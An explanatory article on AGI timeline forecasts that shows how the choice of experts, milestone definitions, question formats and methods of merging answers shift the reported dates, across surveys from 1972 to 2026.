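# How the choice of who counts as an expert shifts AGI timeline estimates

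## What a timeline survey measures and where the choice of experts enters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, and an AGI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. AI Impacts, a research group that also conducts timeline surveys, keeps a running list of them, *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), with 20 entries. The oldest is from 1972, when Donald Michie questioned 67 computer scientists.

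Different groups of experts have given AGI timelines that are decades apart. In 2021 Hyperion Research, a firm of supercomputing analysts, reported that AI experts who believed in AGI at all expected it to take 87 years on average, according to HPCwire's *The State of AI and the HPC Connection* (2021). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a median of 2047 from a survey two years later of 2,778 people who had published AI papers. By January 2025 the heads of AI companies were talking of two to five years, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly meaning AI so good that a company would sooner fire all its human researchers than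 do without it, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much.

Everyone behind these figures could be called an expert. Some of the gap must come from honest disagreement about AI, and some must come from how much happened between 2021 and 2026. But the figures also come from different people, different questions, and different ways of combining many answers into one number.

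### The forecast is a curve

A careful forecaster holds a probability for every year, not a single date. Plot the chance that AGI has arrived by each year and you get a cumulative curve. It can rise or stay flat but never fall, because anything that has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2041. Here is an invented forecaster, speaking in 2025:

| By the year | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | 2065 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
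| Chance that AGI has arrived | 10% | 25% | 50% | 70% | 80% |

Her median year is 2045, twenty years ahead, where the curve crosses 50%. That figure would appear in a headline, but it leaves out the 10% chance she gives to AGI arriving in the next five years and the 20% chance she gives to it not arriving by 2100. Another forecaster could have the same median but be almost certain that AGI will arrive between 2040 and 2050, and the two would want quite different preparations.

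Real curves can stretch over more than a century. The AI authors' merged curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, and AI Impacts puts its 90% point at 2186. A journalist could accurately cite any of those years from the survey.

Some published medians are also conditional on AGI arriving by a certain date, which makes them earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey whose members include AI scientists, economists and people with strong forecasting records. In April and May 2026, the institute asked them how likely AGI was before 2100 and, if it did arrive by then, in which year it would. The median expert answered 80% and 2050.

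The invented forecaster gives 80% to arrival by 2100, so her conditional median is the year her curve crosses half of that, 40%. This happens in about 2041, four years before her unconditional median. For the panel, the calculation runs in reverse. An unconditional 50% corresponds to 62.5% on the conditional curve (0.5 divided by 0.8). That curve reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough, since the person in the middle on one question need not be in the middle on the other. The panel's median appears three years later than that of the AI authors surveyed in 2023 if you compare the published figures, and about ten years later if you correct for the condition.

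### Five choices behind one number

The choice of experts enters first through the sample frame, the list or rule that fixes who can take part. Grace and colleagues used a rule that anyone can check: people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. Other frames on the AI Impacts list include the attendees of a 2009 conference on AGI, the members of the Greek association for AI, and the contributors to a series of reports on nanotechnology and biotechnology. Hyperion's frame was "noted AI experts around the world", which leaves it to the firm to decide who is noted. (It also means that the 87 years, though a supercomputing analyst announced them, are not the opinion of supercomputing people.)

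A sampling frame determines only who could answer a survey. In the preprint of the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report collecting about 21,800 names and finding email addresses for 20,066 of them. Replies came from 15% of the working addresses. The published median represents AI authors in general only if the 85% who did not reply hold similar views. To reduce this problem, the organisers offered $50 for a response and sent repeated reminders. They also described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", which AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains was meant to give people with strong feelings about AI risk less reason to opt in or out.

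The researchers running a survey also have to define the milestone. Grace and colleagues asked the AI authors when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, uses the same initials for "human-level" machine intelligence, a less demanding milestone that requires machines to do almost all tasks rather than every task.

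| Forecast | What machines must do | Whom they must beat | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey: HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than the workers |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 survey: HLMI | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median person paid to do the task | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel: AGI | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A professional at the 90th percentile | Five times the cost of equivalent human labour |
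| HPCwire, 2021 interview: AGI | Learn from experience and make difficult decisions in real time, including in medicine and driving | No one in particular | None |

The 2019 bar is lower than the 2023 one, since machines that failed at one task in twenty would meet only the 2019 bar. The 2026 definition is harder to rank because machines must beat a better worker than in the 2023 definition, but they don't have to do physical work and can cost five times as much. Leaving out physical work could bring the forecast date forward by years. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents thought it would take 17 years for a machine to have an even chance of wiring a new house. The gap between the dates for the 2023 and 2026 milestones depends on how fast robots improve relative to software, and the forecasters disagree about that too, so no fixed number of years converts one date into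 the other.

Once the milestone is fixed, the organiser can either name a year and ask for a probability, or name a probability and ask for a year. Both formats should produce the same forecast. Grace and colleagues assigned them at random, and the median for HLMI was 34 years away when the question named a year but 17 when it named a probability. The headline estimate of 2047 combines answers from both formats.

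Last comes the merging. Suppose five people answer 10, 15, 20, 30 and 150 years. Their mean is 45 and their median is 20, so one outlier more than doubles the headline. Now add a sixth person who answers "never". An organiser who reports a mean has to leave that person out, because no finite number stands for "never", and the mean stays at 45. An organiser who reports a median can keep everybody, and it rises to 25. Hyperion averaged only the believers. Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years and kept it. They could afford to because they averaged curves instead of years. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers (a gamma distribution, which is a standard family of lopsided curves) and took the mean height at each year:

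F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The survey's median year is the year t at which F(t) reaches one half. A person who says "never" contributes a zero at every year, which lowers the merged curve by at most 1/n. However, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates the numerical effect of switching from means to medians as high, and the effect of fitting more flexible curves as minimal.

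### What kind of expert

The word "expert" in a headline covers at least three kinds of competence, and few people have all of them. The first is knowledge of how AI systems work and what the next ones will be able to do. The second is knowledge of how a technology spreads through an economy, including what firms buy, how long they take to reorganise around it, and where regulation or habit slows adoption. The third is skill at forecasting, which means giving events probabilities that, over many questions, closely match how often those events happen.

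Company leaders know the technology well. 80,000 Hours credits them with the best view of unreleased systems, but considers them less reliable because people bullish about AI are the ones who end up running AI companies, and because they have money to raise. Published researchers also know the technology and have less of a stake in any one date. But their knowledge may be narrow, since a researcher can spend a career on a single family of algorithms, which is poor preparation for judging the whole field. Grace and colleagues write that their own respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect progress.

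Superforecasters have the third kind. They are selected for their measured accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a year or so. It is unclear whether this skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away, and the superforecasters who gave AGI dates in 2022 knew little about AI. Some forecasters, such as the group Samotsvety, have a strong record and have also studied AI closely. But people who choose to study AI closely probably already thought it was important, so selecting forecasters with both qualities creates another selection problem. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of recent short-range predictions and found that superforecasters underestimated progress more than AI experts did.

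The second kind of knowledge belongs more to economists, historians of technology and market analysts, whom timeline surveys have rarely sought out. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability exists, when it is deployed and when society changes as a result. They also want econometricians and historians of technology to join the field, which draws on few disciplines.

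How much that second kind of knowledge should count depends on the milestone. It should hardly count for HLMI as the 2023 survey defines it, because respondents were told to ignore adoption. For a world in which machines have taken over most work, it might matter more than anything a machine learning researcher knows. People easily confuse the two questions. The 2023 survey also asked about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and again told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents answered about adoption anyway. Sarma and colleagues describe the resulting estimate as one that requires economic deployment, although the question's wording rules that out. So an economist who gives a late date and an engineer who gives an early one may not disagree,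 because they may be answering different questions under the same label.

None of the three competences settles whether AGI is possible, and some of Hyperion's experts thought it would never happen. In AIwire's *AI Today and Tomorrow Series #2* (2025), Steve Conway, who led that study, connects the dispute over what AGI would require to the old argument about whether mind is separate from matter. Such doubt makes a forecast curve level off below 100%.

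### Dates and distances

Two groups can give the same year without agreeing. The AI authors surveyed in 2023 have a median of 2047, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports the same year for the superforecasters on its 2026 panel. But the AI authors were looking 24 years ahead and the superforecasters 21. The AI authors were considering every task, including physical ones, while the superforecasters were predicting when most of their fellow panellists would agree that a system had met the 2026 definition in the table. The superforecasters' year is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

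Differences in milestones are hard to correct after a survey is done, but forecast dates can be made comparable by subtracting the year of the survey. Years ahead is also closer to what people were thinking, although when Grace and colleagues asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability, some respondents typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of 10, and the team had to subtract 2023. The computer scientists Michie surveyed in 1972 gave a median of 50 years, which points to 2022. Attendees of a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI gave a median of more than 50 years, which points to 2056 or later. On a chart of calendar years, the second group looks at least 34 years more pessimistic, even though both groups placed human-level AI about half a century away.

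Estimates given in years ahead also have a problem, because the number shrinks as time passes even if the predicted date stays the same. In January 2025, company leaders said two to five years, which meant 2027 to 2030. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, report that leaders at the frontier laboratories say one to four years, which is again 2027 to 2030. Such estimates therefore need their survey date, which also limits what the respondents could have known. Hyperion's experts gave their estimate of 87 years before ChatGPT existed. Conway wrote in March 2025 that he would expect a shorter average by then, though few of the AI leaders he talked with saw AGI coming within 20 years.

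## Surveys and forecasts from one group at a time

Most published AGI timelines each come from one kind of expert. A research group surveys published AI researchers, an analyst firm consults its contacts, or a chief executive gives an interview, and readers then compare the dates. Whether that comparison is meaningful depends a good deal on how each source arrived at its date.

### Machine learning researchers

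The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the fullest record of what AI researchers expect. AI Impacts and its collaborators ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the first two rounds, they invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2023 they added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. They kept almost all the questions the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which makes the rounds easier to compare.

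Surveying researchers from more venues doesn't seem to have changed the answers much. Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences had opinions very similar to the full sample's.

The organisers told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the HLMI forecast excludes the chance they gave to a war or collapse that halts research. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether a deliberate pause on AI would count as a disruption. To keep the survey short, the organisers gave many questions to only part of the sample. The 1,714 people who forecast HLMI gave a median year of 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 round and 2061 in 2016. Another 774 people forecast the full automation of labour, and their median was 2116, even though the two milestones sound similar.

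The 2047 figure is based on 1,714 answers, so it is a fairly precise estimate of the average view among people who respond to such surveys, but that precision doesn't mean they agree. Quadrupling a sample roughly halves the sampling error of its average without reducing the disagreement among its members. Grace and colleagues make the same point about their own chart, where the band around the combined forecast is narrower in 2023 than in 2022 even though the individual forecasts had not converged.

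Some of the disagreement is unrelated to profession. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. Both groups had published at the same venues, so if those venues had accepted more papers from one group and fewer from the other, the median forecast for "AI researchers" would have been different.

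Grace and colleagues also approached the date indirectly, through the subject each respondent knew best. They asked people which area of AI they had worked in longest, and how much of the distance to human-level performance that area had covered since they started. If an area has covered a fraction p of the distance in T years, then at the same pace it needs

T(1 − p)/p

more years. Someone who had worked on speech recognition for 12 years, and thought the field had come 40% of the way in that time, would have 18 years to go. The median projection across respondents was 19 years, against 24 when the survey asked about HLMI directly.

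The two figures are more compatible than they first appear. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it depends on the slowest area of AI, while 19 years is the figure for the middle area. But the formula also assumes a steady pace, and 60% of respondents said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, compared with 17% who said the first half. If progress keeps accelerating, 19 years is too long. Still, it is reassuring that researchers give similar estimates when they reason from their own specialty and when they guess about AI as a whole.

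Zhang and colleagues ran one other large survey between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In 2019 they wrote to 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 took part, according to Grace and colleagues. The median forecast for human-level machine intelligence, based on 296 respondents, was 2060.

The 2019 survey set a lower bar than ESPAI and should have produced an earlier date, but the researchers surveyed in 2016, 2019 and 2022 gave 2061, 2060 and 2060. The similarity may be a coincidence, since AI Impacts points out that the 2019 team also reworded many other questions. But it would also happen if respondents had a rough date in mind for "AI as good as people" and gave it without paying much attention to the definition.

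The fourth ESPAI round surveyed over 1,000 authors from top conferences in December 2024, and AI Impacts published its report in September 2026, so even the newest ESPAI answers are two years old. One median forecast, quoted by Todd, was that AI would solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem in 2054, but AI did this in 2026.

Researchers' attitudes, at least, seem to have changed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower one. The questions differ, and a preference about speed isn't a forecast. But a group that has changed its mind about how fast AI should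 progress has quite possibly changed its mind about how fast it is progressing, so I, like some other readers, would treat the 2047 estimate as out of date.

### Supercomputing and industry analysts

Hyperion Research gave few details about its average of 87 years. In the 2021 interview with HPCwire, Steve Conway described the believers in AGI as a "sizeable group" and mentioned one outlier at 150 years. He did not give the number of experts, the size of the believing group or the wording of the question. Without those details, readers cannot calculate a margin of error for the average or tell whether the experts were given a definition of AGI.

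The average is high even without the outlier. The other nine believers averaged 80 years if ten answered, and the other four averaged about 71 if only five did. The believers as a group must have been thinking of the late twenty-first century or later.

The estimate of 87 years is far from the AI authors' dates for HLMI but close to their dates for the full automation of labour, which the 2023 respondents placed 93 years ahead. Conway's description of AGI may help to explain this. He spoke of machines that "can be trusted" with life-and-death decisions in medicine and driving, and people might withhold that trust for decades after the machines became reliable enough to deserve it. An expert who took the question that way would be forecasting when hospitals and regulators would accept the machines, as well as when the software would be good enough.

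Hyperion also studies supercomputing practitioners, the people who design, run and use the machines, but it put its AGI question to AI experts. In the same interview, Conway cited a Hyperion study that found nearly all supercomputing sites were using AI to some extent, mostly to speed up established simulations, for instance by identifying parts of a problem that the simulation can safely ignore. These practitioners would have useful knowledge for a timeline, particularly about how quickly computing power can grow. But we can't infer from their use of AI in 2021 when they expected AGI.

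Industry analysts can also expect AGI very soon. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual industry review, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. This makes the prediction hard to disprove, since someone will surely call some system AGI that year, and hard to compare with other forecasts.

### Company leaders and their staff

Leaders of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were predicting human-level AI by 2026 to 2029, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger summarising early results from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. He wrote that the panel's median expert expected significantly less progress than the leaders did.

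A range like this has no sampling frame or response rate. It depends on which leaders a writer chooses to quote, and each leader may mean something different by human-level AI. A chief executive who says "2027" could mean the median year, the most likely year, or the earliest year that seems realistic.

A forecaster's likeliest year for AGI can be much earlier than her median. The invented forecaster whose median is 2045 has a curve that climbs by 2 percentage points a year up to 2030, by 3 points a year between 2030 and 2035, and more slowly after that. If an interviewer asked her for the likeliest time, she would say the early 2030s, more than ten years before her median. Forecasts of AGI usually have this lopsided shape, because AGI can't arrive earlier than now but could arrive much later. Todd notes that the widely read scenario *AI 2027* showed its writers' most likely course of events,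 which was earlier than their median. Comparing a leader's likeliest year with a survey's median would make their forecasts look further apart than they are.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways of slowing automated AI development. They did not forecast a date, but wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Another signatory, Shengjia Zhao, went further, describing the labs as "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

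A petition attracts people who agree with it, so the signatures can't show what the typical employee believes. But they are evidence that chief executives with money to raise aren't the only people who talk this way, because an employee who wants the government to help slow the industry down is not obviously trying to impress investors.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Some worked at companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and others at universities, including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers disagreed about timelines, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI that improves AI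 would lead to explosive growth.

These people have much the same training, so "machine learning researcher" may be too coarse a category. It is harder to say why the employer matters. Like their leaders, company researchers see unreleased models and may have joined because they were already bullish about AI. They may also have come to share their colleagues' views. Twenty-five interviews can't separate these explanations. Access to unreleased models is a reason to give company researchers more weight, but the other two explanations are reasons to give them less.

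### Specialist forecasters

A few people specialise in forecasting AI. Grace and colleagues collected several of their median years. Holden Karnofsky gave 2060 in 2021, and Ajeya Cotra, who also worked on AI risk, gave 2040 in 2022. In 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave 2043, and the median on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, was 2039. By 2025 the Metaculus median had fallen to 2031. Some of these forecasts are for AGI and others are for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the economy drastically, whether or not it is general.

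All of those forecasts rest on judgement. Forecasters who built explicit models got later and far more scattered dates. A model called biological anchors, which estimates the computing power needed for human-level AI by comparison with the brain, had a median of 2052. Another, semi-informative priors, treats AI research as a long run of attempts and uses the failures so far to update an estimate of the chance of success. Its median was later than 2100. A model based on how often researchers have major insights gave a year after 3000. The people behind these models had broadly similar interests and knowledge, so the choice of method alone can move a date by centuries.

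The AI Futures Project, the team that wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts using a model and judgement, and revises its forecasts every few months. Its main milestone at the start of 2026 was the Automated Coder, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount.

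The model behind those dates relied on time horizons, which measure the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted to "huge weaknesses" in this method. It isn't clear how long a task an Automated Coder would have to complete, or whether any finite length would be enough. Forecasters also disagree strongly about whether the trend will bend upwards, and that assumption can change the date enormously.

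So in August they came to prefer a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the part that AI contributes is the uplift minus 1. They estimate how long this part takes to double and extend the trend:

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is today's uplift and d is the doubling time. With made-up values of 1.5 for u₀ and six months for d, uplift reaches 2 after six months, 3 after a year, 5 after eighteen months and 9 after two years. Somebody still has to decide how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide, but a mistake there matters less. In this example, raising the threshold from 5 to 9 delays the date by only six months. A mistake about the doubling time is more serious, because doubling d doubles the whole wait.

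The August revision shortened the team's timelines slightly, and the November one changed them much more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast, the most aggressive on the team, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

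They responded by forecasting the superhuman AI researcher in several ways. This milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder because the company must be willing to do without its researchers as well as its engineers.

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
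| Extend the labour speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

In the last method, the team uses the model to generate many possible histories from different assumptions, discards those that don't match what METR found, and bases the forecast on the rest. This works if the model is sound. But the model's makers had thought the remaining histories very unlikely, so the model may have a flaw that filtering can't fix. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the failed prediction but did not reach a firm conclusion.

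The agreement between the rows is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the METR estimate and the automation trend both describe Anthropic. If that company is unusual, or its figures are misleading, several rows will be wrong together.

All six team members came to think 2027 likely, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. This second milestone is much closer to most surveys' definition of AGI, though unlike HLMI it excludes manual work.

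Other close observers read the same evidence more cautiously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and argued that many people were only now making changes they should have made months earlier. He also listed six things people mean by a timeline, including the time until an AI has some capability, until it affects the physical world, and until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He reports that in the same month, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was warning of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. These two statements may be compatible, because Christiano's is about a risk and Patel's is about a likely date.

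The difference in dates reflects a disagreement about feedback. The AI Futures Project expects automated research to speed up further research, so that one milestone follows quickly on another. Grace and colleagues asked AI authors about a version of this argument in 2023, and the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, rising to 60% within thirty years. Someone who expects this slower progress will give later dates than the AI Futures Project, even if they agree about what AI can do today.

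### Mixed groups and the comparison as a whole

Some organisers deliberately mix professions. LEAP began with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, as Murphy and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. A mixed panel is less influenced by the habits of one field, but its median depends on the balance of professions, such as how many people come from industry rather than policy.

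Nobody chooses the mix of people in a conference audience. In a poll at a 2018 conference on human-level AI, 37% of respondents expected such AI within ten years. This figure can't be converted into a probability of human-level AI by 2028 without knowing how likely each respondent thought it was. The result would have been 37% if that share of respondents had been certain and the rest had thought it impossible, but if everyone had put the chance at 45%, nobody would have "expected" it and the result would have been 0%.

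| Group | When | Sample | Milestone | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference audience | 2018 | Attendees who answered a poll | Human-level AI | 37% expected it within ten years | 2018 conference poll |
| Machine learning researchers | 2019 | 296 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Median 2060 | *Forecasting AI Progress* |
| AI experts chosen by an analyst firm | 2021 | Not given | AGI, question wording not given | Mean of 87 years, believers only | HPCwire |
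| Machine learning researchers | 2022 | 738 in the whole survey | Every task | Median 2060 | Grace and colleagues |
| AI authors | 2023 | 1,714 | Every task | Median 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| Company leaders | 2025 | Selected leaders | Human-level AI, no shared definition | 2026 to 2029 | Wladawsky-Berger |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Six authors | AI that replaces all human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
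| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Six authors | AI that automates all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |

This table can't show that analysts are cautious, academics moderate and insiders bold, because almost everything else changes along with the group. The dates given by AI authors in 2023 and the AI Futures Project in 2026 differ by twenty years. But the 2026 forecast also followed three more years of AI progress, was for a much less demanding milestone, and rested on a different assumption about what might interrupt research. It came from six colleagues who discuss the subject for a living, while the 2023 dates came from strangers filling in a form. These causes are confounded, meaning that the data would look the same whichever of them was responsible.

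Comparing forecasts made at about the same time removes one of these differences but makes the pattern less tidy. In 2022, Cotra's median was twenty years earlier than the AI authors'. In 2023, Samotsvety's median was four years earlier than the AI authors', and Metaculus's was eight years earlier. Karnofsky's 2021 median was the same as the AI authors' 2022 median. The gap should be steadier if specialists differed from researchers by a fixed amount, although single forecasters are noisy and their milestones also varied.

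Forecasts can also vary more within a group than between groups. In a LEAP survey, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter said 81% and the most pessimistic quarter said 30%, Wladawsky-Berger reports. To measure how much profession adds to differences this large, researchers have to ask people in several professions the same question at the same time.

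## The same questions put to philosophers, AI researchers and the public

When an organiser sends one questionnaire to several groups, everyone forecasts the same milestone in the same format at nearly the same time, and the organiser can combine each group's answers in the same way. A gap between the groups then can't be explained by differences in method or timing, which can easily explain gaps between separate surveys. Sarma and colleagues point out that different framings produce substantially different answers.

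Groups that answer the same questions may give different forecasts for reasons other than their profession. Philosophers and engineers may differ in age, nationality and interest in AGI, and one group may be more likely to reply. People also sometimes choose their profession because of what they already believe about AI. These studies can therefore measure how much the groups' forecasts differ, but not how much a career in philosophy or engineering would change someone's forecast.

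### Four groups in 2012–13

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled about 550 people, of whom 170 replied. The two philosophers defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They wanted a new term because phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" would have tied the questionnaire to particular groups or opinions. The ESPAI team later kept the term but defined it more strictly, so its forecast dates ought to be later than Müller and Bostrom's.

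One of the four groups had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised. Müller and Bostrom describe its members as theory-minded and often critical of claims that progress in AI will be easy. The second group had attended two conferences in Oxford on AGI and its risks, and mostly did technical work. The third group were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers. The fourth group were the 100 most cited living AI authors, who also did mostly technical work and were older than the average academic. Many of them were American.

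| Group | Asked in | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | November 2012 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | December 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | April 2013 | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | May 2013 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
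| All respondents | | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The years are medians that exclude the few people who answered "never". Anyone who belonged to two groups received one questionnaire, and Müller and Bostrom counted the answer in both.

A widely used summary, AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, gives different figures for the most cited authors: 2022, 2040 and 2075. Those are the figures for all respondents combined, so somebody probably copied the wrong row. The paper's figures match the poll's results page on the website of PT-AI, the philosophy conference. The error makes the most cited authors look as optimistic as the AGI conference attendees, but the authors' median was ten years later.

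The combined median of 2040 depends heavily on the mix of groups. AGI conference attendees supplied 72 of the 170 answers and were the only group with a median as early as 2040. Averaging the four group medians, so that each group counts equally, gives 2047.

It is tempting to read the eight years between the philosophy conference and the AGI conferences as a difference in outlook, but it could easily be chance. Answers varied enormously within each group, with a standard deviation of 166 years at the philosophy conference and 144 at the AGI conferences. For two groups with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, the standard error of the difference between their means is

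√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

which here comes to about 30 years. The means themselves, 2092 and 2073, are only 19 years apart. A few answers in the very distant future inflate all these numbers, and medians are steadier, but Müller and Bostrom give no margin of error for the medians. Switching to means also reshuffles the groups. The most cited authors shared the latest median, yet they have the earliest mean, 2072.

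The groups agreed most about how soon HLMI might come. The years by which they gave it a 10% chance of arriving fall within four years of each other, while the years for a 90% chance span 28 years. The Greek researchers gave both the earliest 10% year and the latest 90% year, which suggests that they were less sure than the others, not simply more pessimistic.

Other questions separated the groups more clearly. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. The median was 90% among AGI conference attendees, 60% at the philosophy conference, 55% in the Greek association and 50% among the most cited authors. The groups also disagreed about whether HLMI might come from whole brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a brain into a computer. Among AGI conference attendees, 46% thought it might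 contribute most, while none of the most cited authors did. But people who favoured different routes did not give noticeably different dates, so disagreement about methods doesn't seem to explain the disagreement about timing.

### How little this says about philosophers

Most of the respondents behind the 2048 median were not philosophers, although it is sometimes treated as the philosophers' estimate. The median comes from the 43 respondents at the philosophy conference. Only 20 of the whole poll's 170 respondents named philosophy as their home discipline, against 107 who named computer science, so philosophers would have been less than half of the conference group even if all 20 had been in it. AI Impacts judged from the list of speakers that the conference had a fairly even mixture of philosophers, computer scientists and others. Müller and Bostrom's paper gives no separate date for the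 philosophers.

Those 20 philosophers were also unusual in that they had gone to a conference on AI and then answered a questionnaire about its future. Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to answer it. He told the organisers, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", and called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided.

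Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had not responded either, so they randomly picked 28 non-respondents from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three replied. The one from the philosophy conference expected HLMI decades later than that group's median, and the two from the most-cited group expected it earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for their worry, though they accept that three people are too few to settle it.

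No survey of the philosophy profession as a whole seems to have asked for an AGI date. The obvious place to ask was *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, for which Bourget and Chalmers collected answers from 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. A planning document (PhilPapers, 2020) lists "Human-level artificial intelligence: possible or impossible" among the questions that the organisers considered and dropped, though that question would not have produced a date. The same document describes a target list of around 7,800 philosophers, which would be a good sample frame for a timeline survey.

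The organisers did ask philosophers which kinds of thing have some conscious members, with future AI systems as one of the options. About 39% chose it, according to the Metaculus question *PhilPapers survey mini-series* (Pablo, 2019). Forecasters there had expected about 53%, so predictions of what philosophers think can't replace a survey. The 39% doesn't give a timeline for AGI either, because a philosopher could expect machines to outperform people at every job by 2030 and still deny that they will ever be conscious.

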